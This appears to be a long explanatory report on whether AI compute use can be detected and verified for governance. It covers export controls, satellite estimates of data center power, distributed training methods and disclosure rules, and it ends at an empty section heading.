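# Whether AI compute use proved as detectable and verifiable as governance proposals assumed

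## What compute governance proposals assumed in 2020–2022

Compute governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence through the computing power it needs. "Compute" means both that power and the chips that supply it. From about 2020, researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies argued that governments could monitor the most capable AI systems by monitoring hardware. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model almost for free, but chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. A developer who wants to build a leading model needs thousands of them, usually in one building with a very large electricity supply.

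Governments have since based export controls and reporting requirements on this argument. The people who made it were more confident in some parts than in others. Some parts described existing conditions, while others described tools that nobody had built yet.

### Training runs and how to count them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer starts with random values, feeds in a batch of data (text, for a language model), measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. This repeats with new batches until the data or the budget runs out. Each use of the trained model, called an "inference", takes far less computation than training did.

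Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. Each such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. Older papers measure training runs in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or about 10^20 FLOP.

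Large training runs need many chips. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. One chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would need more than 3,000 years to reach that total. Twenty thousand of them at full speed would need 58 days, and somewhat longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Each chip usually handles a share of the data or the model, and the chips combine their results before the next step begins, so slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers generally put the whole cluster in one large data center for this reason. It calculates that a 20,000-chip H100 cluster announced by Amazon's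 cloud division would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

Trends in compute use favoured the proposals when they appeared. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months and had grown 350 million-fold in thirteen years, while the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more money and using more chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 40% of the growth came from larger numbers of chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from better chips. Developers spent the money because "scaling laws", regularities researchers had measured across many models, indicated that performance would keep improving with more compute.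 A regulator could therefore treat the size of a run as a rough sign of what the model might be able to do, and expect the biggest runs to need ever bigger sites.

### Detecting a site and verifying a claim

The term "monitoring" covers two tasks. In detection, an outsider learns, without the operator's help, that a facility, chip or training run exists. In verification, an outsider confirms that the operator's declarations are true and complete.

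An analyst can detect a new data center from a satellite photograph that shows rows of cooling units and its own electrical substation, then estimate its power supply and from that guess at the number of chips. But if the owner declares that for the past three months the chips only answered customers' queries and trained no large model, the photograph cannot verify this, because the building would look the same from above either way. An inspector would need evidence from inside, such as logs or measurements from the chips, and some assurance that the owner did not leave a second building out of the declaration.

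### The case in full, and four assumptions beneath it

The fullest statement of the argument came in February 2024, after the early proposals. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere, listed four properties that distinguish compute from the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable because large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can deny others its use, whereas nobody can recall a dataset or an algorithm after publication. It is quantifiable because one can count chips and each has a known speed, memory and bandwidth, while researchers' talent has no comparable unit. Its supply is also concentrated, with one manufacturer producing the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

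The paper described how governments could use these properties to learn about AI development. Officials could estimate developers' capabilities from public information about their hardware. They could also require cloud providers and developers to report large training runs, set up an international registry of AI chips, or monitor workloads using methods that protect the operator's secrets. Its authors disagreed about which of these would be desirable and warned that some of the ideas still needed fundamental research.

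Each measure leans on an assumption about what somebody is able to find out:

1. Outsiders can see large sites.
2. Providers can know who uses their chips.
3. Exporters or officials can know where a chip is after its sale.
4. Outsiders can check what a cluster computes.

All four were already present in the papers of 2020 to 2022, in very different states of certainty.

### Seeing large sites

Early authors were plainest about the physical size of the hardware. Heim (2021) wrote in *Compute governance and conclusions*, the third part of a series on compute and transformative AI, that supercomputer centers were normally the size of a football field and needed massive amounts of energy and cooling water, which made compute easier to track than software. His source for the size and energy demand was a 2013 publication from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, so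 the evidence concerned scientific supercomputers rather than AI training sites. He labelled the work exploratory, put it at roughly 300 hours of research, and claimed only that these features "might" make compute more governable than talent, ideas or data.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published a year and a half earlier, Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues (2020) were more cautious about the premise. Their report covered ways for AI developers to make claims that others could check. They wrote that limited transparency kept them from knowing for certain where AI hardware was located, but that it was reasonable to assume a significant majority was in data centers. The closest figure they had was a forecast by the network company Cisco that cloud data centers would process 94% of data-center workloads by 2021, which they noted covered computing in general, not AI specifically.

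In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic proposed that governments take on this monitoring. They argued that for some systems, including language models, the compute used in development was directly related to the system's potential impact. By monitoring where large amounts of compute were in use, they wrote, governments might learn early which companies were about to produce highly capable systems.

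They proposed that officials read research papers and estimate how much computation each result had taken, alongside other indicators such as datasets, benchmark scores and funding. In a footnote, they ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information, so governments would see only what an ordinary customer could see. This early warning system therefore depended on developers continuing to publish, and Heim observed in the same year that they rarely published the total compute behind a model. Five years later, *The Closing Window* (2026) still asked governments to make the reporting of AI capabilities and hardware stockpiles mandatory, arguing that without such visibility a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

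By 2024 the wording was no longer cautious. Sastry and colleagues called AI supercomputers "highly detectable" and cited an estimate that only around 140 data centers worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts. They also raised three doubts. An operator might hide a data center within another industrial facility or put it underground, though nobody had yet demonstrated the latter for an AI supercomputer. The third doubt, in a footnote, is more fundamental. Detectability might suffer if decentralised training, which is spread across many data centers or run on lower-quality chips, became more viable. The inference from a large run to a large building depends on the chips' need to exchange results quickly. If developers find ways to train well with infrequent exchanges over ordinary long-distance links, a very large run could take place at many small, unremarkable sites. Sastry and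 colleagues treated this as a future possibility, which was fair in 2024. But even engineers with no interest in evading detection have commercial reasons to develop such methods, since power for one giant site is hard to find.

### Knowing the customer

Most developers do not own the chips they train on. Brundage and colleagues noted that in 2020 even large AI laboratories relied on cloud companies for some or all of their work, so a single provider had influence over many customers. Providers already ran "Know Your Customer" identity checks, like those banks make, and required customers to follow acceptable-use policies. Brundage and colleagues proposed extending the existing checks to the misuse of AI, perhaps with a forum in which providers would compare their experience of detecting abuse. Heim also counted the dominance of a few cloud providers among the features that made compute governable,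 and added that Google offered its own AI chips only as a rented service. The idea had some official backing by then, since an executive order of January 2021 had directed the US Commerce Department to write identification rules for foreign cloud customers.

The market structure is a good argument that a provider can set terms, but a weaker one that it knows who it is dealing with. A company that rents out chips can check a customer's name, address and payment and still not know who owns the customer, whether the customer is renting the capacity onward, or what the job on the chips is for. The excludability that Sastry and colleagues later described has the same limit. They say that whoever holds a chip can disconnect any user from it. However, the holder must first know which user to disconnect, and the physical nature of the hardware doesn't help with that.

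### Knowing where the chips are

The most confident assumptions were about export controls. In an April 2020 policy paper for Brookings, the Washington think tank, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn wrote without a hedge that exclusive control of state-of-the-art chips "will allow democracies to implement targeted end-use and end-user export controls". As Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains, "list-based" controls name technologies that need an export licence, while end-use and end-user controls name forbidden purposes and recipients. These can allow a chip to go to one buyer in a country but not another, so they work only if somebody knows where the chip ends up.

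The research behind this optimism concerned how chips are produced and supplied. CSET's *AI Chips*, also from April 2020, showed that a country without leading-edge AI chips would struggle because running the same application on older or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times more. It also found that the supply chains for leading-edge chips were concentrated in the United States and a small number of allied democracies, which created an opportunity for export controls. Khan (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, examined each component of that chain to identify where the United States and its allies had the greatest leverage. These findings strongly support the claim that a few governments can decide whether a chip leaves the factory for a given country, but a concentrated supply does not reveal where the chip is two resales later.

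CSET's own *Silicon Twist* supplied the first hard evidence on that in June 2022. It examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by US companies, including Nvidia and Intel. The Chinese military often bought finished systems from universities and private companies that had bought the chips themselves, and US restrictions on military end users did not easily reach those sellers. CSET concluded that a strategy of end-user controls was "likely insufficient", and that a crackdown on intermediaries would be hard because AI chips are difficult to track and the possible vendors are varied.

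The published contracts cover only 97 chips, while a training cluster uses thousands, and they leave out anything the military bought in secret, so they cannot show how large the flow was. They do show that buying through intermediaries was ordinary and open enough to appear in public tenders. So little more than two years after the third assumption was confidently stated, a problem with it had been documented, and the international chip registry in the 2024 paper was still only a proposal.

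### Checking what a cluster computes

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues treated verifying compute use as a research aim, under the heading "high-precision compute measurement". Their central idea, borrowed from accounting, was that an auditor would compare the computing power an organisation has with the computing power it reports using. If a cluster could have delivered 10^25 FLOP over a quarter and the declared project used 4 × 10^24, 60% of the capacity would need an explanation. The comparison can reveal undeclared activity but not what that activity was.

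For this to work, both figures had to mean the same thing at every company, and they did not. Developers had begun to mix number formats within one run, and an operation on 8-bit numbers makes different demands on a chip from one on 64-bit numbers. Some used several kinds of chip at once. Many started from a model that someone else had trained, which left it unclear whose total should include the earlier computation. As a small first step, the authors recommended that one or more AI laboratories account for a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same. They were unsure whether a standard was achievable, what would count as success and who should see the results, and they declined to call for comprehensive reporting from everyone. They had some hope because a growing share of computing took place in the very large data centers of a few companies, which could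 spread a good method widely.

The same report described a technical method of verification that would not depend on the operator's honesty. In remote attestation, a secret key in an isolated part of a machine signs a statement about the machine, such as which version of a program it is running, and a distant party checks the signature. This works best with a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that keeps a program safe even from someone who controls the rest of the computer. In 2020 such enclaves existed on general-purpose hardware but not on specialised AI chips, and adding them would require new investment for each chip design. The report cited one trial in which a small image-recognition model was trained inside an enclave on an ordinary processor. Each pass over the data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and final accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%. These losses were small,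 but the trial was far smaller in scale than training on a cluster of thousands of AI chips, and researchers had already broken some of the assumptions on which enclaves rely.

Given this background, the later claim by Sastry and colleagues that computational power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified" seems too strong. Their detailed discussion supports it for hardware capacity, which can be calculated by counting the chips and multiplying by their specified performance. They were much more careful about use, noting that methods for measuring training compute were not yet fully standardised and that finding a data center does not reveal which models it hosts. Learning that would require the owner to monitor and report what the machines do, which raises privacy problems, and to separate AI work from other work. Even within AI work, most compute went to inference rather than training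 (Amazon's cloud division put the inference share at 90%), so a busy cluster does not indicate a training run. "Quantifiable" thus covered both an established fact about capacity and an open problem about use, which Yonadav Shavit's 2023 design for monitoring large training runs tried to solve.

Brundage and colleagues also warned that a verifiable claim can go unverified because no customer, citizen or official insists on checking it.

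### October 2022

The idea became policy on October 7, 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued controls on advanced chips for China. According to Sastry and colleagues, the controls barred the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations and strictly limited the equipment and software for making such chips. They did not cover consumer products such as gaming chips. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the controls reversed nearly thirty years of trade policy.

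At its core, the rule controlled chips by their technical characteristics and applied to a whole country rather than to named buyers. Four months earlier, CSET had suggested controls based on chip features because officials could not trace individual chips to individual users. It also warned against a complete embargo and thought the controls would need allies' support.

Chipmakers can avoid a limit based on a chip's features by designing chips that fall just below it. Nvidia and others kept selling China slightly slower chips, which BIS judged to give "nearly comparable AI model training capability". According to CSIS, the United States extended the controls to a much larger set of chips in October 2023. The rule covered chip exports, and the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* noted that it did not restrict Chinese companies from training models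 through cloud providers, inside or outside China. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cited a press report that at least one Chinese company had already done so, but cautioned that the report did not show that the provider was outside China.

Two years after the rule, the ability to track the chips themselves had hardly improved. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) wrote that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials could reliably tell who held AI chips after export, and that the controls therefore applied regardless of use or user. Khan and Flynn had expected control of the chips to make targeted restrictions possible. The United States had that control but could only apply it broadly, because it could not see where the chips went.

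## Finding large data centers from public evidence

Of the four assumptions, the visibility of large sites has been the easiest for outsiders to test, because anyone who can buy satellite images can try. The research group Epoch AI keeps an open database of the largest AI data centers, compiled from satellite photographs, permits and company statements. At the end of November 2026 it listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electrical capacity that serves the computing equipment alone. With cooling and other overheads, the sites could draw 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

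The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts (MW). It belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, was second at 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third at 824 MW. Meta and Microsoft each had a site of more than 600 MW.

### From a photograph to a chip count

Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a data center from a company announcement, a news story, a commercial database or a social media post, and then look for it in satellite images, according to its *Methodology*. For example, they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned images of the county for large patches of freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings, and recognised the design from an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Sometimes they find one site while looking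 for another.

From above, a data center resembles a warehouse or a factory. Epoch tells them apart by three features in combination:

- Cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, stands around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in a row along the building.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In China a building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

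Repeated photographs show when the land was cleared, when the roofs went on and when the cooling units arrived. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are detailed enough to show land clearing and roofs. To count fans, Epoch buys images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Permits provide some details that the photographs don't show. Diesel generators pollute, so an American operator normally needs an air quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site at peak demand, so the generators' total capacity is a useful estimate of the site's power. The estimate is less reliable at the largest sites, where backup increasingly falls short of peak demand. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Companies also volunteer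 some figures. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in an annual impact report.

Where no document gives the power, Epoch works it out from the cooling. Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a site cannot run more chips than its cooling can serve. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch built a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is then:

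IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead term allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The model can be tested against a permit for Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which the model predicted 210.5 MW of cooling. The permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

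In the last step, Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power one chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. Epoch rarely knows which chips are inside, so it usually infers the type from what the company was buying one quarter earlier. It then states the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

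Epoch estimates that its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site listed at 500 MW therefore probably has between 360 and 700 MW. Combining several sources can narrow this range. For each building at Abilene, six estimates of total power ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard design because it has no obvious fans outside, though one such building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

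Epoch has published its method but gives little detail on how to analyse the images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A second group would have to work out part of the image analysis for itself before it could check Epoch's results.

### Colossus 2 from cleared land to full power

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* follows the Memphis site from the end of February 2025, when land clearing began next to an existing building. By early September the site had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, and several gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi were not yet fully connected. The turbines looked connected in October, and Epoch dated the first working cluster, with 239 MW of IT power, to that month.

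In January 2026 xAI advertised Colossus 2 as the first AI facility to consume a gigawatt. Within days Epoch, an outside group, used photographs to correct the claim. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) reports Epoch's finding that the cooling on site could handle only about 350 MW, too little to run the advertised 550,000 chips at full power even in winter. Epoch expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May. Its estimates were 490 MW for April and 946 MW for mid-June, so the forecast was slightly early but far closer than xAI's claim.

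The June figure relies on a company filing as well as photographs. SpaceX had by then filed an S-1, the registration document that a US company submits before it sells shares to the public. The filing described three blocks of chips at the site whose servers would need at least 830 MW in total. Epoch's standard multiplier of 1.14 for other computing equipment brings that to 946 MW. The cooling equipment implied about 850 MW and the turbines about 900 MW, so the outside evidence agreed with the filing to within roughly 10% and showed that the last block had been finished. A company with no shares to sell would not have published those numbers, and Epoch would have had only the rougher estimates from the cooling equipment and turbines.

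Such estimates can also change within days. On November 27, 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 second at 946 MW, but it then raised the estimate by 300 MW and ranked the site first. It had projected that the site would reach 1,531 MW in early 2027. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the largest under construction, will reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

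### How much of the world's capacity is in view

Epoch can identify the largest data centers, but much of the world's AI hardware is elsewhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gave the first systematic estimate of how much public data captures. Its dataset covers 500 systems that became operational between 2019 and early 2025, drawn mainly from company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and records of notable AI models. The paper compared the total with estimates of how many AI chips had been made and sold, and concluded that the dataset held 10–20% of the world's capacity.

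Coverage was very uneven. Pilz and colleagues found 43% of the estimated chips at Meta, 20% at Microsoft, 10% at Amazon's cloud division and none at Apple. They found between 20% and 37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's own chips, which it uses internally and seldom discusses. They could match about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a machine, and found official confirmation for only a third of the models. The main reason is that owners decide what to announce, and a company may publicise its largest system to impress investors and say nothing about the rest.

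Epoch's later work depends less on announcements and has higher coverage. In a June 2026 analysis, reposted as *Largest AI Data Center*, it counted 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation at known sites at the end of March, or 26% of the 20.2 million sold through 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 44% in September, across 86 sites. By December 3 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The improvement over the coverage Pilz and colleagues reported is large, although the figures are not strictly comparable because they defined a qualifying system differently.

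Epoch's data is missing half of world capacity, but the missing sites are mostly smaller ones. Epoch looked for the largest sites first and thinks it is unlikely to have overlooked many bigger ones. It generally includes a site only if its planned IT power is at least about 100 MW, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and it mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024.

Large data centers are hardest to find in China. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their data covered 10–20% of the country's total computing performance, but only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale there. They suggested that Chinese owners might avoid publicity to keep American regulators from noticing them, whether or not they had imported their chips legally. They also withheld their method for finding Chinese systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been redacted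 or replaced with malware. Researchers who publish their evidence so that others can check it therefore risk losing access to it.

Satellite images are harder to take down. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs the growth of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia almost entirely from outside evidence. Epoch judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because its cooling fans left coloured streaks in a satellite image. Satellites record each colour band at a slightly different moment, so moving objects such as fan blades leave coloured edges. A later image appeared to show water vapour above the cooling towers. The evidence for another building included parked cars, and for a third it included a local government notice that construction had passed inspection. By August 2026, Epoch estimated that the site had 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

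The chip count is less certain than the power figure because it assumes that the buildings hold Huawei's Ascend chips and relies on a reported occupancy rate for the surrounding district. Epoch's numbers work out to about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at Horinger, against 0.85 at Colossus 2. If Horinger's chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the same building with the same cooling could hold about two and a half times the computing power analysts estimated.

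### What a training run needs

Whether this evidence can reveal a training run depends on the run's size. Suppose a developer trains on H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. If waiting time reduces that to a fifth, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP over the whole run.

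Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It is the largest training run listed by *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch's data, though newer models may well have used more. A run of that size needs about 146,000 chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, and Pilz and colleagues multiply a chip's rating by 2.03 for the rest of the server and the network, then by 1.10 for cooling and other losses. This gives about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, so the run would draw about 230 MW at its peak and roughly 200 MW in ordinary operation. Epoch would have a good chance of finding a site of that size.

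A run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, is fifty times smaller. It needs about 2,900 chips and 4 MW, which is about a twenty-fifth of the power at which Epoch usually starts tracking a site. The chips would fit in one corner of an ordinary commercial data center, where no satellite photograph would reveal the run.

The same run could also go unnoticed inside a very large data center. Epoch puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. If all of them worked on one model at the rate assumed above, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in under five hours.

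Epoch finds that the power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which makes the largest sites easier to see. But the computation that leading systems get from each watt has also grown by about a third a year, according to Pilz and colleagues. At that pace, the power needed for a training run of fixed size halves in about two and a half years, so a run at a legal threshold set in FLOP becomes less conspicuous each year.

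### Who is inside

Even a correct estimate of a site's chips doesn't show who uses them. The older Memphis site, described in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, belongs to SpaceXAI, but in May 2026 its competitor Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of the site's capacity, which required no change to the building. Epoch knows of the arrangement because the companies announced it, whereas Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* marks that site's presumed user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2. Epoch notes that AI developers' rental terms with large cloud companies are often secret, including how much of a given site each developer uses.

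Satellite images also don't show what the computing is for, since training and inference look alike from above. A large site can run many jobs at once, and its average power consumption, which Epoch puts at typically 60–80% of capacity, is little help in identifying them. Whistleblowers, contracts or measurements from inside the facility might reveal what the jobs are.

### When a run has no single site

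All this assumes that a large training run needs a large data center. Engineers have made considerable progress on spreading training across many sites since Sastry and colleagues raised that possibility in 2024.

The obstacle is communication. In the usual method, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and average their proposed changes after every step, so the copies stay identical. For a large model, this means moving hundreds of gigabytes each time, which is practical inside a data center but far too slow over an ordinary internet link.

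DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, lets the copies drift apart for a while. Each of M sites starts from the same parameters, θ, and trains alone for H steps on its own data, ending with parameters θ_m. The sites then share only the average distance they have moved:

Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (θ − θ_m)

DiLoCo treats Δ as a single large training step and passes it to a second optimiser, which also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, this produces much better models than simply averaging the copies, which is what subtracting Δ from θ would do. The sites communicate once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H.

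The original DiLoCo sent everything in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends them in turn while training continues. This lowers the peak load on the connection, but every site must still wait for the slowest. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes that wait. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. A site that fails or falls behind picks up the missed updates when it returns.

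Google's team wanted to make training resilient, not to conceal it, because with enough chips, something is always broken. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, training spent 40% of its time on useful work when the chips ran as one unit and 86% when they were split into sixteen loosely connected groups. The team's actual experiments used thousands of chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that one of Google's runs trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data center.

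Power supply gives companies another motive to divide training runs among several locations. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW if growth continued, more than any existing industrial site uses, and expected companies to respond this way. If the locations are large, satellites will still find them, and an observer would lose only the ability to work out the maximum size of a run from the size of one building.

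Many small sites would be a more serious problem. The closest public example is a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest model yet from a collaborative run of this kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave, and the minimum was eight Nvidia B200 chips, which fit in a single rack and draw about 18 kilowatts with overheads.

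Participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges. From each block of 4,096 changes to the model, they sent only the 64 largest, each rounded to 2 bits. They saved the remainder locally and added it to a later round, so little was permanently lost. The compression made each message more than 146 times smaller, reducing a full set of changes for a model of this size from 288 gigabytes, at 32 bits per change, to about 2 gigabytes. A validating program scored the contributions, partly by testing whether each one improved the model, and a blockchain coordinated the participants.

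On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model answered 67.1% of questions correctly, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B in its own clusters on nearly twice as much text. LLaMA-2-70B did slightly better on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was not fully controlled, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023.

A standard approximation puts the compute of a run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). Applied to the figures that Lidin and colleagues give, it allows a comparison with the frontier:

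| Training run | Where | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Psyche Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Meta's clusters | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 |

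Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Compute also doesn't guarantee a good model. The Consilience checkpoint scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve on its four-choice questions. Public training runs therefore show that scattered hardware can train a competent model well below the legal thresholds, but not how the methods would perform at the frontier. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a simulation to extrapolate from published experiments. He concluded that unless regulators added measures such as chip tracking and whistleblower protection, a well-funded developer could exceed existing legal thresholds on dispersed hardware, though efficiency would fall as the run grew.

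For now, commercial developers have little reason to accept that loss of efficiency to avoid detection. The assumption of a single site still fairly describes how most companies prefer to work, but using a single site is no longer technically necessary.

### Malaysia's plan to require disclosure

Governments can ask data centers for information that photographs do not show. Malaysia has become a major data center location in Southeast Asia, and US officials have pressed it over the possible flow of restricted chips to China. On November 12, 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country would require disclosure by law. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), data centers would have to report their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wanted to know the location of each site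 and the companies behind it. Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 were operating.

Johari said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and then shipped them out again. Electricity use offers a crude check, since chips that have left the country no longer draw power in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* called it virtually impossible to determine the number of chips from power consumption alone. Nvidia rates the B200 at 1,000 watts and the H100 at 700, and either may draw less. With the overheads that Pilz and colleagues assume, 100 MW could supply about 45,000 B200s or 64,000 H100s.

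Even when the chip type is known, a site's electricity use may not reveal that chips are missing. An operator that imported 10,000 H100s and sent 2,000 abroad could run the remaining 8,000 at 80% of their maximum power. The site would then use as much electricity as if it had kept all 10,000 and run them at 64%, and both rates are within the normal range. New chips may also sit in storage for months before anyone installs them. Tom's Hardware concluded that reliable verification would require physical inventories or a way to track individual processors, and noted that Johari had not said whether operators would have to report serial numbers or admit inspectors.

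The plan would add most to what is known about who uses the data centers. Malaysian rules have not until now required data centers to disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, although people in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 GW of capacity served the Chinese market. Johari later confirmed that his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the analyst Royce Tan said this was understandable because most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. He also said that companies that rent out only space and power may know little about who ultimately uses the chips.

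Johari has since limited the requirement to chips under US export controls, which leaves out hardware such as Huawei's Ascend. Malaysia's Digital Ministry expected to bring the bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

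## Training runs reported by their developers

Photographs and permits show that a data center exists but not what its chips compute, so governments have asked developers for that information. A 2023 US executive order, the European Union's AI Act, and state laws in California and New York all use the size of a training run to decide which developers have duties. Under each, developers calculate that size themselves. The rules differ in what officials can check the figure against.

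### The American order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for the national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the requirements (Federal Register, 2023).

The duties covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. These companies had to report what training they were doing or planning, how they protected it from attack, who held the model's weights (its parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the department set its own criteria, the duties applied to any model trained with more than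 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data center, exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The order didn't specify a number format, so the threshold could mean about 100,000 H100s performing 10^15 operations per second each, or about 50,000 using 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed.

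Officials could have used the cluster reports to check the training reports. If a company declared a huge cluster and no large run, they would have had a reason to ask what the chips were doing. But this check would not have covered every reportable run, because some could be done on clusters too small to report. A cluster of 20,000 H100s has only a fifth of the computing power that triggered a cluster report, yet at 40% of its top speed it could complete a run of 10^26 operations, which the developer would have had to report, in 145 days.

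### A reporting rule that stayed a proposal

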